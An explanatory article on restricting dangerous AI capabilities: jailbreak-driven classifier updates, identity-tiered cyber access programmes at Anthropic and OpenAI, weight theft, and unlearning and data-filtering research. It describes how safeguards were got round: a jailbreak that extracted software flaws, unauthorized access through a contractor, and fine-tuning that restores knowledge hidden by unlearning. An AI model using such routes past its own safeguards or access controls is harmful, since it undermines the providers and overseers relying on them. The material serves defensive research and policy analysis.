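Repairing a filter after a jailbreak may make a model less useful to legitimate users. In June 2026 the US government learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its filters. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users for more than two weeks. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, so the jailbreak added little or no capability. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique over 99% of the time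 but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

### Why the provider has to read the traffic

All these filters need the plaintext, which a company that carries end-to-end encrypted messages doesn't have. A chatbot company has it because the model can't answer a question without it. The chatbot company is also a party to the conversation, whereas a messaging company that scanned its users' messages would intrude on a conversation between other people.

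Users still give up some privacy, which false-refusal rates don't measure. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that spread a harmful task over many innocent-looking requests. It says it doesn't train models on this data and that it logs every time a person looks at it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which relaxes the filters for approved security professionals, also requires data retention in most cases and by default lets staff review conversations flagged by software.

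A filter has to process a request but needn't store it, and Anthropic doesn't require data retention for general use of Opus 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes new safeguards for businesses that want Fable's abilities without the 30-day data retention. Anthropic says these safeguards can protect customers as much as storing no data would, while still letting it act against misuse. Eligible organisations will be able to store the records in cloud systems they control.

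## Structured access: separating by user

Structured access lets developers distinguish a security engineer from a thief by who they are, even when both type the same words. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed that developers keep their models on servers and control who can use them and how, rather than publish the weights.

At the time, most of the debate was about which parts of a model to publish. Shevlane thought this could never work well for a dual-use technology, because there is no "sweet spot" at which users know enough to do good but not enough to do harm. One example was DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes gave offensive answers. Microsoft published it without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with the model until they found a substitute for that code online, after which they could use it without restriction.

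A developer can let people use a model without giving them a copy of it. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building. The developer needs use controls, which determine who may use the model and for what. For example, a company that doesn't want its model to diagnose illnesses could remove medical texts from the training data, or leave them in and refuse access to anyone who wants diagnoses. The developer also needs modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from altering the model or building a copy without the restrictions. Keeping the weights on a server prevents much of this.

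OpenAI already managed access to GPT-3 roughly this way. It allowed some uses (such as extracting keywords), banned others (such as spam), and judged the rest case by case. By 2026 the stakes were much higher, and the leading companies had built far more elaborate systems, mostly to control access to their models' hacking capabilities.

### Project Glasswing and the two versions of one model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would get Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. Over 40 more organisations that maintain important software got access. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic didn't plan to release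 the model generally because it had no safeguards strong enough to block the most dangerous outputs.

Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by late May, according to its *Project Glasswing* update. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. It also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such capabilities. Even if only 200,000 need them, the programme had reached about one in a thousand.

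Choosing partners by hand can't reach that many people. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic instead began to vary the filters on one model, lifting the cyber filters only for Glasswing partners. It also planned a version for selected biologists, without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cyber filters still on. Since each of these two sets of filters can be on or off, the same weights can provide four versions of a model without the cost of training each one separately.

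### Anthropic's three tiers

Since October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has offered three levels of access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. The table summarises the current rules.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming suspected flaws | Building exploits, authorised test attacks | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
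| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Every applicant must prove their identity and describe their work, and an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a company with its own testing team must provide evidence of an established security programme and of the testers' skills, and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. A testing firm can qualify with an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for Specialized Access, and Anthropic is moving Glasswing's members into that tier.

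Security requirements increase with each tier. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides the password. Any API key, a secret code that lets a program use the model, must be replaced at least every seven days. From 15 December, the login method must also resist phishing, and long-lived keys will no longer work. Red Team Access adds background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections. Specialized Access adds malware protection and a single company login.

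In every tier, Anthropic retains data by default, can narrow or withdraw access at any time, and bans some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI calls its programme Daybreak. When OpenAI expanded it in August, many defenders had been getting high refusal rates from all the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some general models for work such as analysing malicious software and checking fixes. Daybreak Red adds models trained specially for security research. OpenAI says individuals can apply only for Blue.

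According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an organisation first submits a form, and an outside company, Persona, checks the business. OpenAI then decides which tier to approve. An organisation approved for Red must use a single company login. The strongest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval and by default accepts API requests only from approved network addresses. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that OpenAI at first limited the model to a small number of customers because of how it could be misused. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* states that the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set.

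Approval for Daybreak doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps a customer's data. An organisation that wants no data retention has to arrange this separately, and for GPT-6 Cyber it generally also needs a system called Private Safety Processing.

The tiers differ greatly on some tasks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%.

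Blue removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still refused, because its training had built refusals into the weights. A company can turn off a filter for one customer in a moment, but OpenAI had to train another version of the model to change which requests it refused.

The test contained only advanced requests, so it provides little evidence of how useful Blue is for everyday defence. It may also make the tiers look further apart than they are. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber at the standard length, although it had completed almost none of the advanced requests. It could clearly still build exploits, and whether it refused presumably depended a good deal on how the task was presented.

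### One researcher's application

Suppose an independent researcher suspects a flaw in a free video player and asks Claude to check whether an attacker could exploit it. The filter blocks the request. The researcher has a paid account, so they apply for Defense Access as an individual. They show a passport, take a live selfie if asked, describe their work and secure their account. If Anthropic approves them, which may take two days, access turns on automatically.

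A researcher who suspects a flaw can now ask Claude to confirm it and help report it. Researchers can also use Claude for independent bug-bounty work, in which companies pay outsiders for finding flaws. Developing a complete exploit requires Red Team Access, which isn't open to individuals. This boundary is awkward because a working exploit is often the best proof that a flaw is real. Anthropic warns that its filters may still block some permitted work, and the filters for biology stay on in every tier.

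The researcher could set up a company, but a small testing firm without accreditation or public credit must have been registered for at least a year, have two certified testers, and show evidence of recent work. Even with Red Team Access, the company would need separate approval to use the model for clients.

At OpenAI, the same person would need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. OpenAI doesn't offer the programme in every region. If accepted, they would get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but not from the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users.

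A rejected applicant may never learn why. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user had apparently passed the identity check but was still refused. The user was told that the company couldn't override the result, explain it or accept an appeal. OpenAI now sometimes allows another attempt, but its support staff still can't change a decision or describe the checks behind it. Anthropic lets people reapply after seven days.

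### Why this works for a service and not for a cipher

The researcher can get more help than a stranger because Anthropic's servers take part in every answer. If *u* is the user, *x* the request and *P*(*u*) the set of requests that the provider permits that user to make, the service works like this:

answer(*u*, *x*) = *M*(*x*) if *x* is in *P*(*u*), and otherwise a refusal or a weaker model's answer

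The provider can enlarge *P*(*u*) after checking a passport, or empty it after discovering a crime. A cipher doesn't take the user's identity *u* as an input. A programmer could write an encryption app that checks identity first, but the app would run on the user's own phone, and anyone could use a version without the check. A messaging company can close a criminal's account, but the criminal can encrypt the same message with other software. By contrast, someone who loses access to a hosted model can't run it at home without the weights.

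Suppose 980 professionals and 20 criminals ask a model for the same exploit, and an identity check approves 90% of the professionals and 5% of the criminals. The provider helps 882 professionals and one criminal, and wrongly turns away 98 professionals. These rates are invented, but even a mediocre identity check can separate users whom a text filter could not tell apart.

The provider can also correct a mistake. If the criminal attacks a hospital in the first week, the provider can close the account and search its records for similar behaviour. But it can't take back the exploit. Shevlane pointed out that people can easily pass information on and that a developer can't revoke it. This applies to a model's answers as well as its weights.

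### False identities and borrowed accounts

An identity check establishes who someone is, but it is weaker evidence of what they intend to do. A real security professional can also be a criminal. The companies therefore rely partly on promises and the threat of consequences. OpenAI's terms for organisations require customers to guarantee that their application is true, report suspected misuse, and cover certain costs if someone uses their access to break the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that these measures won't prevent all misuse, but expects them to reduce the risk considerably when combined with its other safeguards. That seems a reasonable aim, though a contract would do little to deter a criminal who uses a stolen identity.

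Some of the security requirements also rely on organisations' promises. For instance, Anthropic asks organisations to attest that they do background checks. It can enforce other requirements itself, such as the limit on the number of users, and it suspends the access of any organisation that exceeds that limit.

The checks can also fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed Blue access from the affected individuals and asked them to apply again. This inconvenienced legitimate users, but OpenAI could at least withdraw the access.

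A small group on a private Discord channel gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. The group got in through a contractor's systems, partly by guessing the model's web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026) reported that one member worked for a contractor to Anthropic, and that the group was still using the model about two weeks later, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that the access had affected its core systems.

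The weak point was one of Anthropic's own suppliers, so stricter rules for Glasswing's partners wouldn't have helped. This was a bad failure for a programme with only about 50 organisations. Still, the group was using the model on servers it didn't control, so Anthropic could shut the group out once it found the route. Anthropic couldn't have done that if the group had downloaded the weights.

Wider access means more accounts to protect, and Anthropic has hundreds of thousands of defenders in mind. If each approved organisation has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of letting an intruder in, 200 organisations will have about one such leak every five years, and 200,000 will have about 200 a year. Each leak would be much less serious than the loss of an escrow key, because it gives the intruder one account until the provider closes it, whereas an escrow key gives access to everyone's messages.

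### Stolen weights

If someone steals the weights, they can bypass every check on users, and the developer can't revoke the copy. Shevlane therefore treated strong defences against theft as part of structured access.

The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte each, fill a terabyte. A thief could copy them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. Limiting the connection to one megabit per second would stretch the theft to about three months and give the developer more time to notice. The developer also has to guard against its own staff and against outsiders who break into staff accounts.

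A model's weights resemble an escrow agent's private key, since a single theft defeats the whole system. But a stolen key exposes private messages that people have already sent, while stolen weights give the thief a capability. Running a very large model also takes expensive computers, which stops many amateurs but not a government. And a stolen model loses much of its advantage when other companies release equally good ones, whereas an old message may still embarrass someone after twenty years.

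A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by training another model on its answers. Shevlane suggested limiting how many questions each user may ask. Fable 5 also has a filter to block such training, because Anthropic worries that a competitor could release the resulting model without safeguards. An attacker with many accounts can spread the questions among them, so quotas and filters probably slow copying more than they prevent it.

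### Approved users who pass the capability on

An approved company could sell access to people the provider has never checked. OpenAI forbids customers from sharing their credentials or putting Daybreak into products for outsiders. But small businesses without security staff need such products, so a separate OpenAI programme lets approved partners build its security models into products and services for clients.

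Anthropic makes a finer distinction, based on how much access an approved firm's clients get to the model. The firm can apply to offer a managed service, in which its own staff use Claude and the client receives only a finished report or repaired code. It can also apply to sell a defensive product, provided that customers can't direct the model or see its raw answers. Products that let customers write their own prompts aren't yet eligible. A shop that wants its website checked loses very little under these rules, while a criminal posing as a shop gets much less than direct access would give. Because the criminal could still ask for a report on somebody else's website, Anthropic requires that the client own or operate the systems covered by a managed service.

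### Defenders who are left out

O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that restricted access favours companies that can afford the compliance work. Those companies depend on free software whose maintainers cannot afford that work and may lack the best tools when they face attackers with automated ones.

The companies have partly answered this. Both let individuals into their lowest tier, and Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations when it launched Glasswing. It also offers maintainers a separate way to access its models. People outside the programmes benefit from the repairs too, since anyone can install a repaired version of Linux. But O'Shei is right that the most powerful tools still go mainly to organisations.

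Foreign defenders face further obstacles. Anthropic considers the law where an organisation operates and the risk that someone will divert the capability or that a government will force the organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious with firms that work mainly for armies, intelligence agencies or the police. These considerations are sensible, but a hospital's security team can't change the country it works in. The US government also has a say in who gets Specialized Access, and its export order in June gave foreign customers reason to worry about losing access they already have.

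Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access concentrates power in AI companies, and replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, as governments do for shops that sell alcohol. Publishing a model lets everyone use it but gives nobody a say in how others use it. This argument supports public rules better than it supports a company's private decisions. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large security projects like Glasswing. For now, the companies make most of the decisions themselves, and rejected applicants have little recourse.

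Exclusion does the least damage if it gives defenders enough time to repair software before attackers get similar tools. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models in the same class within 6 to 12 months. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, about seven months after Glasswing began. The partners had found thousands of flaws long before then. But by May Anthropic was saying that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck, so the number found overstates how much safer the delay made everyone.

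### What defenders reveal about themselves

Access by identity also requires users to give up anonymity. The researcher with the video player has to send Anthropic an identity document and let it keep records of work that may describe unrepaired flaws. Those records would be valuable to a thief, as an escrow agent's keys would be to a spy. Anthropic says it deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases.

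Large customers have more choice about data retention. Organisations that are already exempt from it for Fable or Mythos can use the Cyber Verification Program for internal work without having their data stored. An independent researcher will usually have to let their data be stored or do without the extra access.

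## Unlearning: removing a capability after training

Refusals, filters and identity checks all leave the dangerous skill inside the model. Unlearning is an attempt to delete it. If it worked, someone who stole the weights could remove the refusals and still not get the dangerous skill, and a developer could publish the weights without knowing who downloads them.

Unlearning is also convenient because it can be applied after training. If a finished model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, changing its pretraining data would mean paying for most of the training again, whereas editing its weights takes minutes or hours.

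### How RMU works

The best-known method is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it together with a test of hazardous knowledge with more than 3,000 multiple-choice questions on biology and computer security. The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need instead of the most dangerous facts, because publishing those would itself help attackers. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

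RMU needs two collections of text. The forget set contains the material the model should lose. For biology, this was the scientific papers behind the test questions. The retain set represents what the model should keep, for which Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles.

As a model reads, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list to the next layer. RMU fine-tunes the model to spoil these activations on the forget set and preserve them on the retain set. Let *h*(*t*) be the original model's activations for token *t* at a chosen layer, and *h*′(*t*) the edited model's. Training then reduces the total of two losses:

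forget loss = average of ‖*h*′(*t*) − *c* · *u*‖² over the tokens in the forget set

retain loss = average of ‖*h*′(*t*) − *h*(*t*)‖² over the tokens in the retain set

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The double bars with the small 2 mean squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two lists. *u* is a random direction, drawn once and then kept fixed, and *c* sets how far along it the target lies. The forget loss pulls the activations for every hazardous token towards the same meaningless point, which later layers process poorly. The retain loss is zero when the edited model represents ordinary text exactly as the original did, and α sets how heavily any difference counts.

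Suppose activations were only two numbers and the target *c* · *u* was (6, 8). A hazardous token at (1, 2) would contribute (1 − 6)² + (2 − 8)² = 61 to the forget loss, and training could reduce this to zero by moving the token to (6, 8). If the same edit moved an ordinary token from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1), the retain loss would be only 0.01. But Li and colleagues set α to 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, so that small shift would add 1,200 × 0.01 = 12 to the total loss.

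An earlier version of the method pushed the activations towards those of a novice in the subject. The researchers then found that the direction hardly mattered and that the effect came from making the activations larger, so they switched to a random direction.

The table shows how RMU changed Zephyr-7B's scores. The last three rows are single subjects from the general test, which covers 57.

| Test | Before | After RMU |
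|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 63.7% | 31.2% |
| Hazardous computer security | 44.0% | 28.2% |
| General knowledge, all subjects | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| College biology | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| Virology | 52.4% | 25.9% |
| Computer security | 65.0% | 45.0% |

The general score fell by only one point, so the edit would pass if ε, the acceptable loss of usefulness, were two points. But the virology score fell almost to the level of guessing, so the edited model is close to useless for a virologist. Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest giving approved users the unedited model, which again requires a server and an identity check. They didn't try to remove chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the damage.

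### Hiding knowledge and removing it

After unlearning, a low score on a test of the targeted knowledge can mean that the knowledge is gone, or that it is still in the model but the model can't use it. This difference matters much more when people have the weights than when they can only type questions, because with the weights they can try to restore the model's access to the knowledge.

One way to test whether unlearning removed knowledge or only hid it is to fine-tune the edited model on text that doesn't contain the answers. If the model starts answering correctly again, the answers must still have been in the weights. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, did this to an RMU model with ten examples, and its score on hazardous biology rose from 29.9% to 61.6%, compared with 64.4% before the edit. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove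 Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) reports that after retraining, edited models reached more than 88% of the accuracy of unedited models given the same retraining.

This is unsurprising given RMU's formula, which rewards scrambling the model's activations rather than erasing facts. RMU changes only three layers to do this, and undoing the scrambling is much easier than learning virology.

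Multiple-choice scores can exaggerate the recovery, though. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a small study from 2026, checked the explanations that two edited models gave for answers they had regained. Only 40% to 47% of the explanations supported the answer. Some of the rest contradicted it, which would make the model unreliable for guidance on a long laboratory project.

### Facts that models recognise but no longer state

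Proud and Fram, who work for the AI developer Reflection, ran the broadest recent test of unlearning. They looked for a method that could remove a chosen capability from a trained model, leave related skills intact, and withstand an attacker who fine-tunes the weights or edits them directly to stop refusals. They tested public models with 67 million to 8 billion parameters, using harmless capabilities, such as recalling geography facts and programming in Perl, as stand-ins for dangerous ones. No method they tried met all three requirements.

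Their criterion is stricter than the definition of separability, because harmful performance has to stay below the tolerable level, τ, however the attacker asks:

max *H*_f(round(*a*(*M*))) ≤ τ, over every attack *a* within the budget *B* and every question format *f*

"Round" stands for saving the model at the lower numerical precision that users actually run.

To test question formats, Proud and Fram trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model, to refuse geography questions and to name a plausible wrong place if someone stripped out the refusals. Both copies refused all 159 test questions, such as what the capital of Canada is. With no further fine-tuning, the researchers then had a much smaller model suggest answers, such as Toronto, Vancouver and Ottawa, and asked the edited models a yes-or-no question about each. When the right answer was among the suggestions, the edited models picked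 it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original.

An attacker would have gained nothing from the exercise in this case, because the small model's own majority answers were right slightly more often over all 159 questions than the edited models' choices (85.2% against 83.7%). The two edited copies had also learned to refuse and mislead, which is different from deleting the capability.

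RMU had the same weakness, however. Proud and Fram ran 24 configurations of it on the geography facts. In the eight that edited the deepest layer, the models ranked the right completion first only 47% to 60% of the time, but their yes-or-no answers still favoured the truth for every fact. All 24 configurations also damaged other abilities by more than the limits allowed.

The ability to recognise a correct answer is of little use when the answer is a capital city, but it could be very useful to someone who has a list of ten laboratory procedures and needs to know which one works. A developer who tests a model only with direct questions would therefore underestimate *H*, the harmful performance that remains, and could publish a model that appears to meet the second condition for separability but doesn't.

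### A skill that collapses, or comes straight back

For programming, Proud and Fram gave Qwen3-8B 33 Perl problems, with four attempts at each, and ran the programs to see whether they worked. The unedited model solved 93.9%. The edit was supposed to remove the model's ability to write Perl without lowering its score in either Python or Bash by more than 10 percentage points.

When RMU edited all 36 layers, the model's skill at Perl declined slowly for hundreds of training steps and then collapsed. The number of working programs, out of 132, fell from 60 at step 367 to 15 at step 373. With another method, RepNoise, much of the remaining skill disappeared in a single step.

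Such a collapse is a problem because it can also affect Bash. In three of five further runs with all layers, Bash fell below its limit before Perl had fallen far enough. The researchers then added Bash to the retain set and tried five more runs, but Bash still failed first in every one. In such runs, the model is too capable at one step and too damaged a few steps later, so it may never satisfy both conditions at once. Watching for the right moment also takes a lot of work, because the probability that the model assigned to correct programs, which is easy to measure, was a poor guide to how many of its programs would run.

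Editing a single layer did much less damage to other skills. In all five runs, Perl performance fell by more than half while Python, Bash and general text stayed within their limits. But after fine-tuning on only eight Perl examples, all five models regained at least half of what they had lost. For instance, a model cut from 94% to 41% would be back to at least 67%.

Eight good examples of a rare laboratory technique would be harder to find than eight Perl programs. But a safeguard this easy to undo would still stop only people who made little effort to get around it.

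Resistance to one kind of attack is also weak evidence of resistance to another. Proud and Fram trained three models to keep refusing after someone edited their weights directly, and under that attack the models refused at least 89% of the time. After eight steps of fine-tuning, all three refused 20% of the time or less.

### Edits that vanish, and weights that nobody can locate

Rounding can also erase much of a gentle edit. Training keeps each weight at high precision, but developers usually publish a rounded copy, which loses any change smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of the weight. For example, a weight of 0.0123 can move only in steps of about 0.00006, so a change of 0.00002 disappears. In early runs with two gentle methods, the measured effect on Perl was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the rounded copy than during training. A developer who tested the training copy would therefore publish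 a model with more of the skill than the tests had found. Rounding erased most of the effect of the weakest fine-tuning attacks too, but slightly stronger ones survived, so rounding doesn't protect the model against them.

Proud and Fram tried four ways of limiting collateral damage by finding the particular weights that hold a piece of knowledge and changing only those. None was clearly better than an untargeted edit. One method left the facts in place when the edits were weak and damaged neighbouring facts when they were strong. It also sometimes selected the same parts of the model for different facts. Another lowered accuracy on film facts from 90% to between 66% and 70% before it damaged related facts. A third seemed to make the removed facts hard to recover, but so did several edits to randomly chosen parts of the model.

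The earlier idea was to remove only the skills that a harmful task needs and no useful task does. Even if such a skill exists, it may be impossible to remove on its own, because the model stores it in the same weights as skills that people want to keep. Perl and Bash are different languages, but most of the broad edits couldn't remove one without damaging the other.

All this evidence comes from small models and harmless subjects. Larger models might store their skills more separately, or less, and planning a weapon differs from writing short programs. Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning after training "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today", and their results support this. They also say that open models haven't yet reached the level at which removal becomes critical, but AISI's results for Kimi K3.1 Pro make that harder to accept for hacking.

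One of their plans is to make the model unlearn the links between the steps of a dangerous task instead of the individual facts. This might preserve more of the knowledge that biologists and security engineers need, but they haven't tested it yet.

### Trying to spare the neighbouring skills

A month before that paper, *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) proposed a mathematical way to protect benign skills. The method starts from pairs of requests on the same subject, one hazardous and one benign, such as exploiting a flaw and checking that a repair works. It records the activations the benign requests produce and finds their main directions.

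Part of each layer multiplies its incoming activations *h* by a table of weights, *W*. An edit that adds Δ*W* to the table changes the output by Δ*W* *h*. If the columns of *V* are the benign directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, Ronchetti restricts the change to

Δ*W* (*I* − *VV*ᵀ) *h*

where *I* leaves a list of numbers unchanged and *VV*ᵀ picks out the part of it that lies along the benign directions. Subtracting one from the other leaves only the part that benign requests don't use. With two numbers per activation, suppose every benign request produced something like (1, 0) or (3, 0), and a hazardous one produced (3, 2). The filter would turn the benign activations into (0, 0), so the edit couldn't affect them, and the hazardous one into (0, 2), which the edit could still change.

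Real activations are less tidy, so Ronchetti usually protects the directions that account for 95% of the benign activity and leaves the rest of that activity exposed. In the edited layers, the protected directions made up only about 8% of those available on average, which left plenty of room for the edit. One version of the method trains a small add-on to become worse at predicting hazardous text, while the other calculates the whole edit in one step, without training.

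The trained version did best on Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. After the edit, the model complied with 1.5% of hazardous requests, down from 17.9%, and still accepted all 519 benign test requests. But its score on hazardous computer security questions fell only from 49.3% to about 48%, so it kept almost all of the knowledge. Ronchetti acknowledges this and concludes that the edit mainly steers the model towards refusing. SmolLM3-3B almost never refused before or after the edit.

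On Granite-4.2-3B, the trained version's hazardous score fell from 38.4% to 28.1%, but its general knowledge score also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%. The perfect score on benign requests is weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures only whether the model agreed to answer, not whether the answer was good.

Ronchetti tested the method against fine-tuning, for 100 steps on one model. An edit without the filter lost half its effect within 30 steps, whereas both versions of the filtered edit showed no recovery. But the test tracked the multiple-choice score, which the edit had lowered by little more than one percentage point, or about two dozen questions out of 1,987, so there was hardly anything to recover. The edit mainly affected refusals, and the test didn't measure whether that effect survived fine-tuning. The study also didn't compare the method with RMU. The method is a promising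 way to make a model refuse more precisely, but it is not yet evidence that anyone can remove a dual-use skill without losing related ones.

### An edit that resisted fine-tuning

Better evidence comes from *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026), a method that Proud and Fram didn't test. It starts from an explanation of why earlier edits are so easy to undo. When a model processes text about hazardous biology, its strongest activations mostly represent things that text shares with ordinary text, such as the word "the" or the general idea of a virus. Older methods concentrate their changes on these shared representations, which damages general ability. An attacker's fine-tuning changes the same representations, so it easily reverses the edit.

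RepSelect weakens the shared part of each change before applying it, leaving mainly the part specific to the hazardous material. On Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, the edit reduced the average probability per token of the correct answer to 0.017 on hazardous biology facts. Ten rounds of fine-tuning on related hazardous facts raised it only to 0.033. An attacker who knew how the method worked did no better. Across three models and five subjects, the reduction that survived fine-tuning was 4 to 40 times larger than with the best of five older methods, including RMU. General knowledge stayed within 1% to 2% of the original.

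This is an advance in tamper resistance, and it shows that an edit can survive retraining on more than a handful of examples. The comparison somewhat favors RepSelect, because Sondej and colleagues stopped every method once it had changed the model's handling of ordinary text by a small fixed amount, and RMU had barely started to work by then. The attacker also had fewer than 300 short texts on biology, much less than a determined group could collect. The main measure was how readily the model produces an answer, so it could miss a remaining ability to recognize the right answer, like the one that survived in the geography tests. The general-knowledge score is an average, so it could hide the loss of a single subject, as a similar average hid the loss of virology under RMU.

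RepSelect has also removed only sets of facts and habits such as flattery, and nobody has shown that it can remove a practical skill such as programming in Perl. Suppressing knowledge during pretraining may be more durable than removing it afterward. In *DETER* (2026), models of up to a billion parameters whose medical knowledge was suppressed during pretraining were much harder to reteach than models edited with RMU.

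## Data filtering and removable modules: separating during training

Unlearning mostly hides knowledge that remains in the model. If the developer instead filters a subject out of the training data, there is no hidden knowledge to restore, so an attacker who holds the weights has to train the model on that subject from scratch. That should raise *B*, the attacker's budget, from a handful of examples to a large collection of expert text.

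Moonshot's removal of security data from Kimi K3.1 Pro was a weak test of this idea, because the model had already learned about security in pretraining. A proper test requires training models from scratch, with and without the material, and comparing them. This is expensive, so these experiments use small models.

### Filtering 400 million documents

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the nonprofit EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford, is the most thorough public test. They trained a series of models with 6.9 billion parameters, under a computing contract worth $476,000. They wanted the models to lack the knowledge needed to answer the hazardous biology questions in WMDP, the test Li and colleagues introduced along with RMU. That knowledge is a fairly harmless stand-in for what a weapon-maker would need.

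Running a large AI model on all of the roughly 410 million documents in the training data would have been too expensive, so the researchers filtered in two stages. The first stage checked each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from hazardous biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, stayed in. This check took almost no computing because looking up words doesn't require an AI model. In the second stage, the researchers used a small classifier to select which of the remaining documents to drop. The two stages together added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

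The researchers compared a strong filter with a weak one. The strong filter dropped every document with two or more listed terms, without using the classifier, which removed 8.4% of the main training data. The weak filter did the same for most of training but used the classifier for the last 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens, where specialised text was more common.

The word list dropped a lot of harmless text. On a labelled test set, it caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Its terms include "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "memory B cells", which doctors and biologists use routinely.

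### What the filtered models didn't know

Ignorance is hard to measure with a multiple-choice test. Guessing scores 25% on every test in the table, but always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology test. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

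| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| General knowledge, 57 subjects | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |

Filtering brought the models' scores down to about the level of guessing when they couldn't compare the answer options, but scores stayed nine or ten points above that level when they could. Some of that gap is probably due to test-taking skill, but the table doesn't show how much.

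General knowledge hardly changed under the weak filter. But as with RMU, an average over 57 subjects can hide a loss in one of them. The researchers also tested high-school and college biology separately, but they left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap so much with the hazardous questions. The study therefore doesn't report separately how much a virologist would lose.

### Teaching the missing subject

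The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the hazardous papers for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models' scores stayed low. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred steps, so O'Brien and colleagues describe this as more than a tenfold improvement.

They also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, as a company might when adapting a model to its own documents. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. It did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the hazardous subjects.

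In absolute terms, 305 million tokens isn't much. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost perhaps $100 to rent, and anyone able to run it could run a longer one. O'Brien and colleagues expect the main obstacle to be getting good training text, noting that WMDP's data and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. But an attacker wouldn't need the questions and could start from published papers, so the researchers' other estimate of tens of thousands of dollars seems more realistic. Most lone amateurs couldn't afford that, but a government easily could.

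### Supplying the missing pages

A model trained on filtered data can still use information supplied in its prompt. To test this, the researchers made 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked each question with and without the summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using it, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

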